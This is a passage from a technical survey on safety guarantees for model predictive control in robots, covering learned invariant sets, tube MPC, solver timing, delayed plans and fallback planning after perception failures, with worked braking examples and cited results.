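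For some models, engineers can compute an invariant set instead of learning one. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) does this for dynamics modeled by a neural network, and guarantees recursive feasibility for an MPC controller in simulated driving. The set is invariant for the network's dynamics, so the guarantee holds for a real car only if the network predicts the car's motion correctly.

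### Moving the safe-set constraint along the plan

A plan that passes through a safe set is as useful as one that ends there, because the robot can follow it into the set and then stay safe. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues, 2023) uses this to cope with gaps in a learned safe set.

Suppose the planned state 10 steps ahead is in the set. One cycle later, the same state is 9 steps ahead, so the planner can require the plan to be in the set at step 9, then at step 8, and so on. It also penalises plans that end outside the set. As soon as a later state in the plan is in the set, the hard constraint moves to that state. In the example with the gap, the constraint stays on a state before the gap while the end of the plan crosses it.

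If the constrained time step becomes the current one before the plan has returned to the set, the robot aborts its task. It computes and follows a trajectory that brings it to rest from the last planned state in the set. The abort requires only that the robot can stop from every state in the set and that the solver finds the stopping trajectory in time, so the set need not be invariant.

The 2023 tests ran each controller 100 times on a simulated three-joint arm that had to reach a position close to a joint limit. The network predicts the highest safe joint speed, and every controller in this table stayed 10% below it except the one without a terminal condition.

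| Controller | Completed | Aborted safely | Violated a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No terminal condition | 67 | – | 33 |
| Penalty for ending outside the set | 80 | – | 20 |
| Hard terminal condition, with abort | 54 | 37 | 9 |
| Receding constraint, with abort | 65 | 33 | 2 |

The count of two failures in the last row is a little optimistic, because the simulation assumed that the abort was ready when needed. Computing one took up to 3.4 s, while the arm needed a new action every 5 ms. A faster method took up to 0.07 s, which is still 14 control cycles, and led to 14 failures.

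*Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that solves, in parallel, a separate planning problem for each step at which the plan could be in the safe set. The robot uses the plan that is in the set at the latest step. In 500 simulated runs per controller, again with a three-joint arm, the parallel version with a 15% speed margin completed 11.6 percentage points more tasks than the receding version, at a similar failure rate (1.8% for the parallel version). With only four processor cores, two of the three ways of choosing which steps to test still outperformed the receding constraint.

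The speed margin mattered more for safety than the choice of controller. With a 2% margin, the parallel version failed in 13.4% of runs because 91% of its aborts failed. The aborts were still too slow for a real robot.

*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) addressed the computing time and corrected an error in the 2023 proof. That proof assumed only that the robot can always return to the set within $N$ steps, where $N$ is the length of the plan. However, the planned state that satisfies the receding constraint can change from cycle to cycle, so the robot may never be able to return at the step where the planner needs it to. The corrected theorem requires that the robot can be back in the set after the same number of steps, at most $N$, whichever state in the set it starts from.

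The corrected guarantee for the receding constraint doesn't cover the set with the gap. A braking robot is always back in the set within four steps, but with a ten-step plan and speeds of up to 4 m/s, no single number of braking steps leaves it in the set from every starting state. For example, ten steps of full braking take the robot from 3.25 to 1.25 m/s, which is in the gap. The guarantee for the parallel version does cover this set, because each of its problems tests a different step.

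Lunardi and colleagues tested how often a learned set violates these conditions, using 100,000 states near the set's boundary for an arm with four moving joints. The solver found no way to satisfy ordinary invariance from 0.91% of the states, and no way to satisfy the parallel version's condition from 0.02%.

They sped up the abort computation by learning a smaller set of states, from which the arm can stop within 45 steps, and by running only one solver iteration. Computing an abort then took 1.7 ms on average and less than 5 ms in 99.8% of cases. In 400 simulated tasks near a ball and the ground, the receding version failed in less than 2% of runs when the speed margin was above 30%.

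The arm never failed in these tasks when it used the simplest terminal set, which required every plan to end at rest. However, its cost was then always more than 30% above the optimum. The controllers with a learned set failed a few times, but their cost was 15% to 18% above the optimum.

A real six-joint Unitree Z1 arm then followed a box held by a person, who deliberately led the arm towards obstacles. The receding-constraint controller violated no limits. However, it planned from its own previous prediction instead of the measured state, because joint friction would have interfered with feedback. The experiment therefore did not test how well replanning corrects errors. A full control cycle also took longer than the allotted 10 ms in 8% of cases, which the researchers attribute to their Python code.

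### An outdated terminal condition

On the wet floor, the robot can brake at only 1 m/s². Suppose it updates its dynamics model but keeps the terminal condition $d \ge v^2/4$ from the dry floor. With a horizon of 1 s, a robot at 4 m/s can slow to 3 m/s within the plan and covers 3.5 m. The old condition requires another $3^2/4 = 2.25$ m, so the planner lets the robot approach to 5.75 m before it has to brake. To stop, it needs $3^2/2 = 4.5$ m after the end of the plan, or 8 m in total.

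| Horizon | Latest braking point | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s (old value function alone) | 4 m | 2.8 m/s |
| 1 s | 5.75 m | 2.1 m/s |
| 2 s | 7 m | 1.4 m/s |
| 3 s | 7.75 m | 0.7 m/s |
| 4 s | 8 m | 0 m/s |

The horizon matters again once the value function is wrong, because the updated model correctly predicts the motion within the plan and the old condition underestimates only the stopping distance left after the plan ends. The planner also loses recursive feasibility. If the robot starts braking at 5.75 m, the planning problem has no solution one cycle later.

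DualGuard would not get even this partial benefit. Its cost contains no penalty for collisions, so its filters would let the robot keep rolling to 4 m even if the simulated trajectories used the correct deceleration. Borquez and colleagues acknowledge that the precomputed value function may hinder DualGuard's use in rapidly changing environments, and suggest updating the function online.

For the robot and the wall, the update only requires setting $a = 1$ in the terminal condition, which gives a limit of 8 m at any horizon. For most robots, the update requires one of the methods for updating value functions described earlier, or a network that takes the changed condition as input.

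Derajić, Bouzidi and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Neural Terminal Constraint for MPC-based Collision Avoidance in Dynamic Environments*, trained such a network for moving obstacles. The safety value can never exceed the current distance to the nearest obstacle, so they write it as

$$\hat V(x) = F(x) - \hat R(x), \qquad \hat R(x) \ge 0,$$

where $F$ is the distance at the end of the plan and $\hat R$ is the network's output. One network reads the predicted positions of the obstacles and sets the weights of a second, much smaller network, which computes $\hat R$ inside the planner. A real wheeled robot with a 1 s horizon avoided crossing pedestrians in all 10 trials. Three other MPC planners without a learned terminal set managed 4, 7 and 7 out of 10. Planning took 4.2 ms on average.

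The design guarantees that $\hat V$ is at least as conservative as the distance alone, but not that it is conservative enough to prevent a crash. For the robot and the wall, the correct $R$ is the stopping distance, $v^2/(2a)$. A network trained on a dry floor would still subtract $v^2/4$ on a wet floor, where the robot needs more distance to stop. This satisfies the guarantee, but the robot still crashes. Derajić and colleagues also assume that obstacles keep a constant velocity, even after the plan ends.

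Retraining the network is rarely possible during operation. Lunardi and colleagues needed about 10 hours to generate the training data for four moving joints and 72 hours for five. When they tested different safety margins against errors in the arm's mass and inertia, they changed the joint limits and obstacles in the simulator, because changing the controller's limits would have required training a new network each time.

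An engineer can instead make the precomputed part conservative from the start. If the terminal condition always assumes brakes of 1 m/s², it is correct on the wet floor. On a dry floor, a filter based on this value function alone would brake 8 m from the wall instead of 4 m. A planner with a 1 s horizon and the correct dry-floor model can wait until 5 m. It slows to 2 m/s over the first 3 m, and the cautious condition then requires only 2 m more. The short plan therefore recovers 3 of the 4 m that the conservative value function would waste. This approach works only for changes within the range the engineer allowed for.

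For other changes, the planner can switch to requiring that every plan end at rest, a condition that stays valid on any floor. But the robot must be able to meet this condition when the change occurs. On the wet floor with a 1 s horizon, it can do so only if it is moving at 1 m/s or less.

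## Model error, disturbances and late solutions

An MPC monitor accepts an action if its model predicts that a safe plan can follow, and that plan serves as the fallback. Both the monitor and the fallback depend on the same prediction, so a model error can cause the monitor to accept an unsafe action and the fallback plan to fail as well.

Suppose the brakes always deliver only 80% of the deceleration that the model predicts, so full braking gives 1.6 m/s² instead of 2. The monitor lets the robot roll at 4 m/s until it is 4 m from the wall. The robot then brakes fully and hits the wall at 1.8 m/s. Replanning makes no difference, because the brakes are already fully on.

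Replanning does help if the robot has braking power in reserve. Suppose it plans to brake at 1 m/s² over the last 8 m. If it simply executes this plan, it again hits the wall at 1.8 m/s. If it replans continuously, it commands a deceleration of $v^2/(2d)$ at each moment, which rises as the robot falls behind its plan. Its speed at distance $d$ is then

$$v = 4\left(\frac{d}{8}\right)^{0.4} \text{ m/s}.$$

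The braking command reaches its limit of 2 m/s² when the robot is 25 cm from the wall and moving at 1 m/s. The robot needs 31 cm to stop, so it hits the wall at 0.45 m/s. Every new plan starts from the correct state but uses the same incorrect braking model.

Requiring every plan to stop 7 cm before the wall would have prevented this collision. Without replanning, the robot would have needed a margin of about 2 m.

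### Planning with a tube

Tube MPC combines feedback with a margin to guarantee that the robot stays within a region around its nominal plan, called the tube, as long as disturbances stay within a given bound. The planner computes the nominal plan assuming no disturbances, and a simple tracking controller keeps the robot close to it.

For a linear model with nominal state $z$ and nominal action $v$, the equations are

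$$
\begin{aligned}
z_{i+1} &= A z_i + B v_i, \\
x_{i+1} &= A x_i + B u_i + w_i, \qquad u_i = v_i + K(x_i - z_i).
\end{aligned}
$$

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the deviation $e = x - z$:

$$e_{i+1} = (A + BK)\,e_i + w_i.$$

The planned actions have cancelled out, so the possible deviation is the same for every plan and engineers can compute it in advance. The method then works as follows:

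1. Choose a bound on $w$ that includes model error as well as outside disturbances.
2. Choose the gain $K$ so that deviations shrink over time.
3. Compute a set that the deviation can never leave. This set is the tube's cross-section.
4. Tighten the constraints. The nominal plan must stay at least the tube's width away from obstacles, and must leave the motors enough reserve for the tracking controller.
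5. In each cycle, solve the tightened planning problem and apply the first nominal action plus the correction.

As an example, take a slow robot that can change its speed instantly, up to 2 m/s. In each 0.1 s step, its position may deviate by up to 2 cm from the prediction. The tracking controller changes the speed by 1.85 m/s per metre of deviation, which removes 18.5% of the deviation per step. The bound on the deviation then follows

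$$\delta_{i+1} = 0.815\,\delta_i + 2 \text{ cm}.$$

*Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) uses the same recursion, with the same factor of 0.815, for a two-wheeled balancing robot.

| Steps ahead | Largest deviation with tracking | Largest deviation without tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 cm | 2 cm |
| 5 | 6.9 cm | 10 cm |
| 10 | 9.4 cm | 20 cm |
| 20 | 10.6 cm | 40 cm |
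| 50 | 10.8 cm | 100 cm |

With tracking, the bound never exceeds $2/0.185 \approx 10.8$ cm, so the nominal plan must stay at least that far from the wall. The tracking controller may need to add up to $1.85 \cdot 0.108 = 0.2$ m/s, so the planned speed must not exceed 1.8 m/s.

Tightening also restores recursive feasibility. The nominal model has no disturbances, so if each new plan starts from the nominal state the previous plan predicted, the earlier proof applies to the tightened problem. Every state in the tube around the terminal set must also be safe. If the robot measures a deviation larger than the tube, the disturbance bound was wrong and the guarantee no longer holds.

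*Real-Time Model Predictive Control Algorithms for Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance* (2026) points out that a fixed tube adds no computing time during operation, because engineers tighten the constraints once, offline. But like other precomputed objects, the tube can go out of date. If a slippery floor doubles the disturbance in the example to 4 cm per step, the robot needs a tube of 21.6 cm. Overestimating the disturbance from the start keeps the tube valid but makes the robot more cautious.

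Using the same tube width for the whole plan is also wasteful, since the robot can't deviate far in the first few steps. In a *FaSTrack* (2021) simulation, a tube that widens along the plan shortened a flight from 14.6 to 13.4 s. *Robust Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control for Autonomous Racing on Three-Dimensional Tracks* (2026) makes the tube's size part of the planning problem. Aggressive manoeuvres widen the tube, so the planner can choose a gentler one when there is little room.

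*Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis* (Fang and Chou, 2026) presents a method that recomputes the tube and the tracking controller along with the plan on a graphics processor. In a simulation of a quadrotor with six state variables, ordinary MPC hit an obstacle in 6 of 31 runs and the tightened version in none. Computing the tracking controller took about 3% of the total time. In a separate test with a simulated car, a learned HJ value function led to collisions in 6 of 31 runs, while their method had none. The tube doesn't formally cover the error from linearising the dynamics, so the guarantee for nonlinear robots is only approximate.

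*Semi-Infinite Programming for Collision-Avoidance in Optimal and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested extra margins on a real mobile robot in narrow corridors. The controller with the margins violated its constraints less often and less severely than the one without. Its median computing time was 19 ms, compared with 13 ms without the margins, in a 50 ms cycle.

### Violations between time steps

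Most planners check constraints only at the time steps of the plan. Hsu and colleagues warn that a robot must also be safe between those steps. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) acknowledges that its guarantee holds in continuous time, while its implementation checks only at sampled times.

Another margin prevents collisions between time steps, when the robot is never further than half a step's travel from a checked position. At 4 m/s with 0.1 s steps, that distance is 20 cm, so enlarging every obstacle by 20 cm is enough. An engineer might use 0.2 s steps to lengthen the horizon, but the margin would then be 40 cm, which could leave no path through a doorway.

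Planners can avoid this loss by constraining the path between positions. *Improved Corner Cutting Constraints for Mixed-Integer Motion Planning* (2025) describes a common rule that two consecutive positions must lie beyond the same side of an obstacle, so the straight line between them can't cross it. This rule also forbids some efficient paths around corners, which the paper's constraints are meant to allow.

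### Worst-case and probabilistic margins

A tube based on the worst case allows for disturbances that all push in the same direction. If the disturbances are random and independent, the errors they cause partly cancel. Suppose each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 cm and the robot has no tracking controller. After 25 steps, the total error has a standard deviation of 5 cm, so a margin of two standard deviations is 10 cm. A worst-case planner that allows 2 cm per step needs a margin of 50 cm.

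Model errors are rarely independent from one step to the next. Weak brakes, for example, stay weak, and a recurring error of 1 cm per step adds up to 25 cm after 25 steps. Schoellig and colleagues list ignoring such correlations among the simplifications engineers make when propagating a learned model's uncertainty along a plan.

They give an example of a car on hilly ground with a speed limit of 0.6. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a standard deviation $\sigma$ with each prediction, learns the shape of the ground from measurements. The planner requires

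$$|v| + \beta\sigma \le 0.6.$$

With $\beta = 0$, the car exceeded the limit. With $\beta = 2$, it had no observed violations but performed its task less well. Adding measurements from a stretch of ground missing from the data reduced $\sigma$ and recovered some of the lost performance. However, more data doesn't always make the margin $\beta\sigma$ trustworthy. If the model's basic assumptions are wrong, $\sigma$ can be small even where the model has no data and its predictions are wrong, which makes the margin too small where the car needs it.

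A useful requirement has to limit the probability of violation over a whole plan or mission. If a planner allows a 1% chance of violation at each step and takes ten steps per second, the chance of getting through one minute without a violation is $0.99^{600}$, or about 0.2%, assuming violations are independent. Over a long mission, such a requirement approaches a worst-case guarantee.

### Estimating changed dynamics during operation

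A margin large enough for every possible floor would make the robot very slow, so robots also estimate their dynamics as they move. Common methods include Kalman filters, which adjust the model's parameters after each measurement, and Gaussian processes that keep only the most useful data.

The estimate can be worse than a cautious guess until it approaches the true value. Suppose the robot starts braking at 4 m/s on the wet floor, where the true deceleration is 1 m/s² and the old estimate is 2 m/s². Every 0.1 s, it measures the deceleration and moves the estimate 20% of the way towards the measurement. After half a second, the estimate is 1.33 m/s² and the speed is 3.5 m/s. The planner predicts a stopping distance of 4.6 m, but the robot needs 6.1 m. The monitor would therefore accept plans that actually stop the robot up to 1.5 m beyond the wall's position. The estimate takes more than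 a second of braking to come within 0.1 m/s² of the true value.

It's safer to keep a range of possible braking decelerations and plan for the worst one. The robot might start with a range of 1 to 2 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 8 m at 4 m/s. If its measurements are accurate to within 0.3 m/s², a single reading of 1.9 on a dry floor rules out everything below 1.6, and the stopping distance falls to 5 m. Since the range only shrinks, any fallback plan that was safe for the old range is safe for the new one, so the update preserves recursive feasibility. This is the same idea as Batkovic and colleagues' condition that predicted failure sets may only shrink.

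The argument fails if the true value lies outside the first range or if the floor changes again. After another floor change, the robot has to widen its range, which can invalidate its stored plan.

Some measurements require the robot to act, such as a brief brake test on a wet floor. In dual control, the planner adds a term to its objective that rewards such actions and weighs this reward against progress on the task. Updating the model constantly can require too much computation for an onboard computer, so event-triggered methods relearn it only when its predictions become inaccurate. The robot's safety margins must still cover the errors it makes by acting on the inaccurate model before the update.

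### What fits into one control cycle

The solver can use only part of each cycle. The planner for automated cars in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) reserves 30 ms of a 50 ms cycle for the solver and leaves the rest for communication and steering delays. The paper also states that no one can generally guarantee that the solver will finish in time.

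Solvers use this time differently. Active-set methods start with a guess at which constraints will be binding, solve the simpler problem that results, and revise the guess until it is correct. First-order methods take many steps that each require little computation, and can reuse matrices computed in advance. *TinyMPC* (2023) used such a method to run MPC on the microcontroller of a Crazyflie. Interior-point methods take fewer steps, but each requires more computation, and the methods are harder to run in parallel.

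Nearly all of them save time by starting from the previous solution, which is called a warm start. Many robots also run only one optimization iteration per cycle. The controller in *Anti-Gravity Walking by a Flying Humanoid Robot* (2026) does this and continues the optimization in the next cycle.

The table shows recent measurements of solve times. The first row comes from *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC* (Wikner, Arnström and Axehill, 2026), the next five from *μMPC* (Nath and Chou, 2026), and the last from Fang and Chou.

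| Robot | Horizon | Processor | Constraints | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazyflie quadrotor | 15 steps | 168 MHz microcontroller | Motor limits | 1.4 ms, slowest |
| Crazyflie quadrotor | 75 steps (1.9 s) | 168 MHz microcontroller | None | 25 ms, average in flight |
| Simulated quadrotor | 100 steps | Raspberry Pi 5 | Motor limits, one obstacle | 43 ms, median |
| Simulated quadrotor | 100 steps | Jetson Orin Nano, CPU | Motor limits, one obstacle | 7.1 ms, median |
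| Simulated quadrotor | 100 steps | Jetson Orin Nano, GPU | Motor limits, one obstacle | 4.5 ms, median |
| Simulated quadrotor | 100 steps | Desktop CPU | Motor limits, one obstacle | 1.3 ms, median |
| Unitree Go2 quadruped | 25 steps (0.5 s) | Desktop GPU | Obstacles | 16 ms, average |

The Go2 model has 61 state variables, far more than the four that Weekly and Bayen's grid solver can handle on similar hardware. Fang and Chou measured the 16 ms without a tube, but in another test the robot also computed its tube in real time at 50 Hz.

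Nath and Chou's planner is fast because it uses a learned model that describes the robot with many more variables, which makes the dynamics approximately linear. This lets them invert the largest matrix before deployment and reuse the inverse when goals or obstacles change. If the dynamics themselves change, for example because a propeller cracks, they need a new model and a new matrix, so the planner has as much trouble with such changes as a stored value function does.

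Averages and medians don't show the slow solves, which matter most for safety. *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports an average solver time of 8.3 ms for a walking humanoid, with single solves of up to 13.6 ms while the robot was being pushed.

Wikner and colleagues searched systematically for the drone states that take the solver longest. For a linear model, the possible states divide into a finite number of regions, and the solver goes through the same sequence of steps for every state in a region, so timing one state per region covers them all. They timed about 1.2 million states this way. Timing the same number of random states missed the slowest cases. The analysis requires the solver to start from the same initial guess each time, so they gave up warm starts.

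The worst-case solve time of 1.4 ms fits into the 2 ms cycle, but it holds only for states similar to those in a recorded flight. Over a wider range of states, the solver sometimes exceeded its limit. It also exceeded the limit in flight after the controller was retuned to react more strongly, and the drone dropped below its target height. An emergency manoeuvre may well take a robot into states for which its engineers haven't timed the solver.

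A solver that runs out of time can return its latest attempt, but Nath and Chou warn that this attempt may violate the constraints. When 50 simulated quadrotors planned around each other, none collided. With 200, planning took 32 ms and 2.6% collided. The fixed limit on iterations may partly explain these collisions. To catch constraint violations, Lunardi and colleagues check the constraints after every MPC iteration. The check is fast because it only evaluates an existing plan.

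### Safe plans that the solver misses

Even with unlimited time, a local solver can miss a safe plan. Suppose a robot must pass a post with its centre at least 0.5 m to either side. A wall on the left keeps the centre within 0.4 m of the post on that side, while the right side is open. If $y$ is the centre's offset to the left of the post, the constraints are $|y| \ge 0.5$ and $y \le 0.4$. Passing on the right at $y = -0.5$ would be safe.

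Many solvers replace each constraint with a linear approximation around the current guess. If the guess is $y = 0.1$, then $|y| \ge 0.5$ becomes $y \ge 0.5$, which contradicts $y \le 0.4$. The solver reports that the problem is infeasible and never tries the right side. It would have found the safe plan at once from a guess of $y = -0.1$.

If the solver misses a safe plan that exists, the monitor raises a false alarm, but it does not accept an unsafe action, because the robot can check any plan the solver finds. Starting the solver from the previous plan, called a warm start, usually helps because that plan already passes obstacles on a side that works, but it becomes a disadvantage if a new obstacle blocks that side.

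One remedy is to start the solver from several guesses. *GATO* (Du, Adabag and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver that handles tens to low hundreds of trajectory problems at once on a graphics processor, enough to try both sides of several obstacles. Mixed-integer planners represent passing left or right of each obstacle as an explicit choice, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of obstacles.

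Sampling-based solvers such as MPPI need no linear approximation, and they can sample paths on both sides of an obstacle. They can still miss a narrow gap. If one random trajectory in 1,000 fits through it, a planner with 1,000 samples misses it 37% of the time, and one with 5,000 samples misses it 0.7% of the time. Sampling also requires a model that is fast to simulate. DualGuard's simple car model was fast enough, but a planner that Nath and Chou tested took 559 ms to sample actions using a learned model of camera images.

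### Plans that arrive late

Even a correct plan can be unsafe by the time it arrives. Suppose the robot measures a distance of 4.1 m at 4 m/s, and the solver takes 0.1 s to find a plan that brakes immediately and stops 10 cm from the wall. When the plan arrives, the robot is only 3.7 m away. It follows the plan and hits the wall at

$$v = \sqrt{4^2 - 2 \cdot 2 \cdot 3.7} \approx 1.1 \text{ m/s}.$$

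The planner must therefore start from the state the robot will be in when the solution arrives. It can predict this state because the robot will follow the old plan until then. With a delay of 0.1 s, the robot must start computing its last safe stop at least 4.4 m from the wall. If the brakes might deliver only 1.6 m/s², this distance increases to 5.4 m.

Communication and sensing can add to the delay from the solver. In Nath and Chou's Crazyflie experiment, the solver could finish 40 plans per second, but radio links and motion tracking limited the full loop to about 15 updates per second.

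If the delay varies, the robot can start every plan at the same fixed time after the measurement and hold early solutions until then. *Optimal Delay Compensation in Networked Predictive Control* (2025) studies how long this wait should be when the controller runs on a remote computer. With a longer wait, fewer plans arrive too late, but the robot acts on older measurements. *Real-Time Nonlinear Mixed-Integer Model Predictive Control With Horizon-Tail Relaxations* (2026) shortens the delay by doing much of the computation before the measurement arrives. Its method solves a simplified problem from a predicted state, then a smaller one once the robot measures the real state.

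If the solver misses its deadline, the robot must use a plan it has already checked, normally the stored one. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) adds two alternatives for a car. The car can use the solver's latest safe intermediate result, or a stopping trajectory that a separate controller computes in parallel.

*Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026) applies these rules to delays that can last most of a minute while a language model on the robot's computer interprets a sign or a delivery request. The robot simulates following its current plan for up to 10 s and then braking. Its deadline is the latest moment at which braking would still keep it clear of walls and predicted pedestrians. At the deadline, the robot brakes whether or not the language model has answered.

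If the solver returns an answer in time, the robot schedules the switch to a new route after a fixed delay. It can't know exactly what state it will be in then, so it computes a box of possible states and checks the new route from each corner. If the check fails or takes too long, the robot keeps the old deadline. The margins come from simulated errors and hold with a chosen probability, as long as real conditions resemble the simulation.

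In 81,000 simulated missions, the robot never hit anything while moving. For one task, following the current plan until the deadline reduced late arrivals by 64% compared with stopping as soon as the language model started to reason. However, the simulated pedestrians never gave way, and in 23% of missions they walked into the robot after it had stopped. When the language model and the planner ran live on a Jetson AGX Orin, the robot rejected two to seven times as many new plans as in the offline simulations, so it stopped more often. Pedestrians walked into it in 32% of those missions.

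## Fallback planning after a perception failure

Replanning corrects errors only if the robot's position estimate is accurate. Suppose a camera measures the distance to the wall, and its image freezes at 9 m while the robot is rolling at 4 m/s. In every later cycle, the planner still uses 9 m as the distance and finds a plan that stops in time, so the monitor approves the next action. The robot hits the wall at 4 m/s, 2.25 s after the image froze.

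A planner can allow for estimation errors that stay within a known bound. But a neural network that interprets camera images can be wrong by any amount when the images differ from its training data. The MPC monitor can't detect this error because it starts its predictions from the wrong estimate. The robot therefore needs a separate detector to trigger the fallback, and the fallback has to work without the failed sensor.

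In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) design the detector and the fallback together. In every cycle, their planner prepares for a possible perception failure in the next.

### Recovery sets

After a perception failure, the robot still has some reliable measurements, $y = g(x)$. In the wall example, $y$ is the speed from the wheel sensors. These measurements don't determine the full state, or the robot wouldn't need the camera. A recovery set $\mathcal{X}_R$ is a set of permitted states in which the robot can stay by using only these measurements. That is, some recovery policy $\pi_R$ satisfies

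$$f\big(x, \pi_R(g(x)), w\big) \in \mathcal{X}_R \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}_R \text{ and every allowed } w.$$

This is the same as the definition of a safe set, except that the policy receives $g(x)$ instead of $x$. Many safe sets do not meet this stricter definition. For example, a robot that circles between obstacles has to see them to stay safe, while a robot at rest in front of the wall only has to keep its brakes on. The table lists the recovery sets in the paper's simulations.

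| Robot | Camera provides | Still reliable | Recovery set | Recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that is landing | Position | Tilt and velocity | At least 2 m above the ground | Level out and climb |
| Drone that crosses a road | Position | Tilt and velocity | Landed beside the road | Stay on the ground |
| Taxiing aircraft | Heading and distance from the centreline | Speed | Stopped on the runway | Keep the brakes on |

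### Two plans with the same first action

Fallback-Safe MPC optimises two action sequences from the current estimate $\hat{x}_k$. The nominal sequence $u$ pursues the task. The fallback sequence $u^F$ leads to the recovery set and may react only to $y$. The designer also chooses a set $\mathcal{E}$ of estimation errors that count as normal. Let $\mathcal{R}_i$ contain every state the robot could be in after $i$ steps of the fallback, given any error in $\mathcal{E}$ and any allowed disturbance. The planner then solves

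$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u,\,u^F}\quad & \text{task cost of } u \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \mathcal{R}_i(\hat{x}_k, u^F) \cap \mathcal{F} = \emptyset \quad \text{for } i = 0, \dots, H, \\
& \mathcal{R}_H(\hat{x}_k, u^F) \subseteq \mathcal{X}_R, \\
& u_{0|k} = u^F_{0|k},
\end{aligned}
$$

along with the motor limits. The last line makes both plans share their first action, as in contingency MPC. If the detector raises an alarm at cycle $k$, the new estimate is useless, so the robot follows the rest of the fallback plan from cycle $k-1$, as it would after a solver failure, and then the recovery policy.

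When the robot is approaching the wall, the fallback is to brake fully, which requires no distance measurement. Suppose errors of up to 0.5 m count as normal and a cycle lasts 0.1 s. At 4 m/s, the robot may roll for one more cycle only if the camera measures at least 4.9 m to the wall, which covers 0.4 m of rolling, 4 m of braking and 0.5 m of error.

A larger $\mathcal{E}$ gives the detector more time to react but makes the robot brake earlier. When the image freezes, the error grows by 0.4 m per cycle and exceeds the 0.5 m limit in the second cycle, so the detector has to react within 0.2 s. With a 2 m limit, the detector would have about half a second, but the robot would always have to start braking at 6.4 m. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone advise designers to include at least the errors that occur in ordinary conditions before weighing caution against frequent fallbacks.

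### What the safety theorem assumes

They prove that the robot satisfies all its constraints before and after the alarm, under these conditions:

- The planning problem has a solution at the start, and the detector raises no alarm in the first cycle.
- Disturbances stay within their bounds, and the remaining measurements are exact.
- While errors are normal, the recovery policy keeps the estimated state inside the recovery set as well as the true one.
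- The estimation error stays in $\mathcal{E}$ in every cycle before the alarm.

The proof is the standard recursive feasibility argument, with the recovery policy as the terminal policy. The shifted plan's reachable sets lie inside the previous plan's, because the previous plan already accounted for every estimate the robot could have received.

The third condition can fail for harmless reasons. For example, an aircraft that has stopped just inside the edge of the runway may appear to be just outside it, and the planning problem may then have no solution even though the aircraft is safe. The remedy is to trigger the fallback whenever the planner finds no solution.

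The last condition is the hardest to meet, and the planner can't check it. It depends entirely on the detector.

### Calibrating the alarm

The detector in the aircraft simulation uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then restores it. It restores unfamiliar images badly, so its error serves as an anomaly score. But the score doesn't show how wrong the position estimate is, and someone has to decide which score should trigger the alarm. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone use conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives an error guarantee from recorded examples without assuming a particular distribution. It works in three steps:

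1. Run the robot in the conditions expected at deployment while also measuring its true state. A supervisor that knows the true state triggers the fallback at the first perception fault, so these runs are safe too.
2. For each run with a fault, record the anomaly score in the first cycle in which the error leaves $\mathcal{E}$.
3. During deployment, compare each new score with the recorded ones, and raise the alarm unless nearly all of them are higher.

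With $N$ recorded faults and a setting $\delta$, the probability of missing a fault is at most

$$\delta + \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

Suppose the robot has recorded 39 faults and the designer accepts a miss rate of 10%. Since $1/40$ is 2.5%, $\delta$ has to be 7.5%. The rule then raises an alarm as soon as the score reaches the third-lowest recorded score. A new fault goes undetected only if its score is among the three lowest of all 40. The probability of this is 3 in 40, or 7.5%.

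The method records only one score per run because scores within a run are strongly correlated and can't count as separate evidence. One score is enough because the alarm only has to sound by the time of the first fault.

Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% requires at least 20 recorded faults, and guaranteeing 0.1% requires at least 1,000. The guarantee weakens if the faults at deployment differ from the recorded ones. For example, if 10% of future faults come from smoke, which never occurred during calibration, the miss rate could be up to 10 percentage points higher than the bound. The theorem includes a term for this difference, but nobody can calculate it without knowing what the new faults will look like.

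### Simulated drones and taxiing aircraft

The drone simulations assume a perfect detector. In the first, the camera fails 1.5 s into a landing. With Fallback-Safe MPC, the drone breaks off the landing and climbs away, while a drone with ordinary tube MPC crashes. In the second, the drone must cross a 2 m wide road and may make an emergency landing on either side, but not on the road. It slows down before the road and crosses only once it has a fallback plan that ends on the far side. A comparison planner that looks for a fallback only after the failure comes down on the road. Each scenario is a single illustration, so the results don't show how often the method fails.

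The larger test used the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A neural network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. The aircraft had to stay within 6 m of that line. When it started to rain 20 s into a run, an aircraft without a fallback left the runway in all 20 demonstration runs.

Heading errors of up to 7° and position errors of up to 1.3 m counted as normal. Even errors within these limits restrict how far the aircraft can safely be from the centreline. For example, an aircraft that brakes at 1 m/s² from 5 m/s needs 12.5 m to stop. A heading error of 7° moves it 1.5 m sideways over that distance, and the position error brings the total to 2.8 m. To be sure of stopping on the runway, the aircraft must therefore keep its estimated position within about 3.2 m of the centreline.

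Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone calibrated the detector on 100 runs and tested it on 900. In about a third of the runs, conditions such as darkness, rain, snow or image noise set in after 13 to 19 s. The share of missed faults stayed below the guaranteed bound at every setting. False alarms (fallbacks in runs without a perception fault) were close to zero even with a bound of 5%. With a bound of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where it stopped, it would otherwise have left the runway.

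About 33 of the 100 calibration runs would have had bad weather, so the lowest miss rate the method could guarantee was about 3%. The method also cannot resume the task after an alarm, so an aircraft that stops for a passing shower stays where it is until someone restarts it.

### Hazards that the state does not include

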